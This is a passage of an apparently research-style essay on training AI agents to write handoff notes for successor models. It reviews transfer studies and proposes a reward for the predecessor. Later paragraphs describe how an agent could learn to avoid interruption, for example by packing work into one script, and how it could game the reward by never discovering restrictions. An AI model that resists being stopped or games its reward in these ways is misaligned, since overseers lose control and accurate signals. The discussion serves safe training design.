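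A summary can be numbers instead of text. In *Remember Less, Adapt Longer*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) train agents on small games and mazes. Each agent's long-term memory is four lists of 256 numbers, and the agent learns what to store only from later rewards. Replacing this memory with one from another task pushed the agent's behaviour towards that task, which shows that the memory affects what the agent does. But only the network that wrote the memory can use it directly, and a person can't read it.

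Training can make a model's text less readable. In *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026) describe reasoning models that mix languages, and note that GPT-6 Astra plans its moves in some games in an algebraic shorthand it invented. They also measured the effect on a partner. After ordinary training on competition mathematics, a model that alternated reasoning steps with its own untrained version kept 94.3 percent of its solo performance.

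These examples are about reasoning rather than notes, and trained summaries seem to have fared better with new readers. SumOne's training involved no particular agent, and its authors tried the same summariser with four other models on SWE-bench Verified:

| Agent | Own summaries | SumOne's summaries | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 52% | 55% | 63% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 54% | 58% | 65% |
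| GLM-5.3 | 61% | 66% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 66% | 74% | 78% |

All four did better with SumOne's summaries than with their own. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which had also been the judge during training, gained the most. That could mean the summaries suit that model especially well, though it may be a coincidence. The gain also varied with the harness. On the web research test, it was 4 and 7 points in two harnesses, but 0 and 1 in the others.

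*MemPrism* (2026) found something similar with models that work from images. A system trained to select an agent's memories for one model raised that model's success rate by 10 points. Used unchanged with three other models, it raised their success rates by 2 to 9 points.

Two other transfer results show that good instructions for writing summaries carry over to a new model, but they don't show that one model's notes help another. *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) improved the instructions for writing summaries using GPT-5.6 Luna, and the same instructions raised MiniMax-M3's score from 79.6 to 84.1 percent. Min and colleagues had similar success moving instructions from MiniMax-M3 to Kimi-K2.7-Code. In both tests, the new model read summaries it had written itself.

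In Li and colleagues' swap test, GLM-4.7-Flash did better with Qwen3.5-27B's summaries than with its own. But they ran this test before training, and they didn't check whether summaries written by an agent trained with CompactionRL help a different agent.

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* reports that most of what agents lost at a handoff disappeared through repeated compression, not because a new agent took over, so a change of reader may not be the biggest problem. The notes also fell short because the agents writing them hadn't yet worked out the rules of the game, and training in note-writing can't supply that knowledge.

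None of these studies had people continue the work from the trained notes. The closest evidence is only that another model, Claude Opus 5, rated the CompactionRL summaries slightly better.

Training with a different partner seems feasible. Jiao and colleagues trained a model to write solutions jointly with a frozen copy of its earlier self. After every word, a coin flip decided which one continued, and the algorithm rewarded the trained model when the joint solution was right. The model became about as good at working alone as one trained normally, and it kept 99.8 percent of that performance when the two took turns. Jiao and colleagues point out, however, that a joint success doesn't prove that the weaker model understood its partner. *VH-GPO* (2026) trains a small student model on simulated household chores. After a failure, the student learns partly by imitating a teacher model's steps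 towards a state from which the student can finish alone. Without that part of the training, the success rate fell from 94.8 to 80.5 percent. Neither method involves notes.

### A proposed reward for the predecessor

None of the methods above stops an agent at an unpredictable moment and rewards it according to how well several different successors continue. The reward below would do that. It is a proposal without any test behind it, and its weights are only illustrative:

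reward = *S* − 0.2*E* − 2*B*

*S* is the share of successors that finish the task, *E* is their average number of steps divided by the step limit, and *B* is the average number of broken restrictions or repeated outside actions per successor.

Suppose the harness stops the customer migration in a simulated company at a random moment. Three successors continue from identical copies of that state, each with a limit of 100 steps. A successor counts as finished when it has done all the permitted work and reported that the deletion is waiting for approval.

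| | With a vague note | With a full note |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | Finishes in 60 steps | Finishes in 30 steps |
| Stronger model | Finishes in 40 steps | Finishes in 20 steps |
| Weaker model | Deletes the old table, runs out of steps | Finishes in 55 steps |
| *S* | 0.67 | 1 |
| *E* | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| *B* | 0.33 | 0 |
| Reward | −0.13 | 0.93 |

If the same model had been the only successor, the vague note would have scored 1 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.88, close to the full note's 0.94. Testing with a weaker successor as well exposes the missing restriction. Comparing notes written at the same stopping point would train the agent to write better notes, and comparing different runs of the same task would also train it to leave its files in good order.

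The main drawback is the extra computing power required. Suppose ordinary training uses eight runs of each task. If the harness stops two of them, has the agent write four notes at each stop, and gives every note to three successors, that adds 24 continuations. If each continuation is half as long as a full run, together they equal 12 more runs, so training takes 2.5 times as much compute. Doing this for one task in ten would add 15 percent. A developer could use reconstruction as the reward for the other tasks, since it takes less compute.

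The share of interrupted runs also determines how much tidying the agent learns to do. Suppose that keeping its notes up to date lowers an agent's own success rate from 70 to 68 percent but raises its successor reward from 0.4 to 0.6. If 20 percent of runs are interrupted, updating the notes raises the average reward by 0.2 × 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.024, so training encourages it. If only 5 percent are interrupted, updating the notes lowers the average by 0.009, and training discourages it.

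An agent might also learn to avoid being stopped. Jiao and colleagues switched models between words because they expected that a model that could lose control only at the end of a sentence would stop ending its sentences. Similarly, an agent that can be stopped only between tool calls might put a day's work into one script. The harness should therefore time interruptions by the clock, whatever the agent is doing. It should also compare interrupted runs only with each other. Otherwise, if interrupted runs earn less reward on average, training could teach the agent to prevent interruption, which would make it harder to control.

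The penalty for breaking a restriction needs to be large. Suppose a note left out the ban on deleting the table and saved each successor 20 steps. If the penalty were 0.1 instead of 2, the steps saved would outweigh it even if one successor in three deleted the table. But a large penalty encourages notes that forbid too much. So in some simulated runs, the head of data should give permission to delete the table, so that a successor that still refuses fails the task. The simulation should also keep its own list of restrictions, because otherwise an agent could avoid the penalty by never discovering any.

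The agent may also learn wording that works only on its three training successors. A developer can test for this with models that weren't used in training. The limits that keep a predecessor from putting the whole solution in a test note should also apply during training.

The reward also doesn't measure whether a person can use the note. Engineers could take over a few dozen training runs at intervals to check this, since taking over thousands would be far too slow. If the reward keeps rising while the engineers take longer to resume the work, the notes are becoming harder for people to use, and the developer should change the reward before training further.
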